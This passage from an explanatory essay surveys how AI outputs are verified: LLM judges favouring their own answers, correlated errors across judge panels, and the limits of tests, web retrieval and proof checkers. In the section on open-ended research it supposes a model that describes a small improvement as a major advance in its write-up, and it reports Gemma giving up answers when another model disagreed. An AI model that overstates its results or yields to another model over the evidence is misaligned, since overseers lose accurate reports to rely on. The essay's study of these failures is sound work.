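In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as generators and verifiers. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. In the example above with $p = 0.2$, the gain is 49 percentage points. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family.

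One reason may be that reasoning models have already done much of the checking, which leaves less for another review to add. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's. But this doesn't explain why a model would be especially lenient towards its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

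Models that rank answers also favour their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, so a label saying "yours" can't have caused the bias here, although such labels did affect ratings in Chae's study of story ideas. Naming the models slightly weakened the bias.

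*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much apparent self-preference is just poor judgment on difficult questions. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell which answer is better, so it will sometimes choose its own by chance. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined then lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The difference was 11.9 points for the 32B version, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased toward its own answers.

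Guesswork is a less likely explanation for Ansari's results, because all eight models favoured their own answers. Random ranking would pull a model's own answers towards the middle of the list, which would help models with weak answers and hurt those with strong ones. The models may have recognised their own style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges showed more bias towards outputs that they identified as their own. But a model could also favour an answer just because it makes claims that the model would also make, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent that.

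Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth if their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21 between judges, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, but its correlation of 0.56 made it equivalent to only 1.4. Its members made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

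*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, and that models from the same developer make especially similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found little sign of the developer pattern among the best models. Errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

Judges' accuracy matters as well as their independence. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). Judges can also be useful when they are only partly independent. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was better at selecting DeepSeek-V3.2's right answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 itself was.

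### Running code, looking things up and checking proofs

Other checks get their evidence from outside any model. Running a program shows what it does, regardless of what the model that wrote it predicted, but poorly chosen tests can miss errors. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that asked for a function to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers. Some developers therefore use hybrid verifiers, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as running the tests first and then using a learned judge to assess qualities such as style or safety.

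Retrieval means searching for documents and comparing a claim with their contents. Meituan's developers used it to make sure their training questions had only one answer. One model wrote a question about an obscure subject, and another searched the web to confirm that the intended answer met every condition. Other models looked for different answers that met the conditions, and if they found one, the software added another condition to the question.

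A retrieved page can supply a birthday that the model never learned, but the page may be wrong, or the model may misread it. When Obeso's team used Claude with web search, it wrongly flagged some correct names and dates. Retrieval therefore has its own $t$ and $f$, even though its evidence comes from outside the model.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false positives, so $f$ is zero and every accepted proof is right, however weak the generator. More attempts then help, because each one is another chance to find a valid proof and no invalid proof can pass.

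A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a valid proof that it does. The author also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A statement can also be too narrow. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it covers what matters.

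### Open-ended research

In research, it is often unclear what a formal statement or test should require. Suppose a developer gives a model a budget for experiments and asks it to invent a better method for training AI. The model finds a small improvement but describes it in its write-up as a major advance.

The model in this example has plenty of outside evidence, because it can run its experiments and measure the outcomes. But someone still has to decide whether the comparison was fair and how strong a claim the results support. Running the code again would confirm the results without revealing that the write-up overstates them. Another language model could review the write-up, but it might be persuaded by the same weak arguments.

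### How these checks compare with the senses and other people

Search results and program output give a model information that its own generator didn't produce, somewhat as the senses do for a person who is daydreaming. These sources can also be unreliable. Meituan's developers deliberately trained their model with tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete results. This raised its score from 13.3 to 20.5 on a test where the tools had similar faults, and slightly raised its score on the ordinary version.

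But the passenger sees the bus without deciding to look for evidence, while a model gets search results only if it or the software around it runs a search. A model that is confident in an invented reference may never search for it. The senses are also little help with many of the claims models get wrong. Looking around a room won't reveal a stranger's birthday, so people have to rely on records and other people for such facts too. Proof checkers have no close equivalent in perception, because they settle a precisely stated question, whereas the senses provide evidence that a person still has to interpret.

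Other people's corrections are more like the comments of a separate verifier. In his review of Hirstein's book, Levy suggests that listeners' reactions might partly make up for a confabulating patient's damaged checking. But these reactions might also just prompt the patient to change the story, and some case studies seem to support this. Language models show both patterns. DeepSeek's generator could use a verifier's criticisms to repair its proofs, while Gemma gave up its answers too readily when another model supposedly disagreed.

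The comparison with other people is weaker when the verifier is a second language model without tools. A therapist who tells the psychiatrist Schnider describes that she is a patient has seen her medical records and knows today's date. The second model has only the conversation and what it learned in training, perhaps from many of the same web pages as the first.
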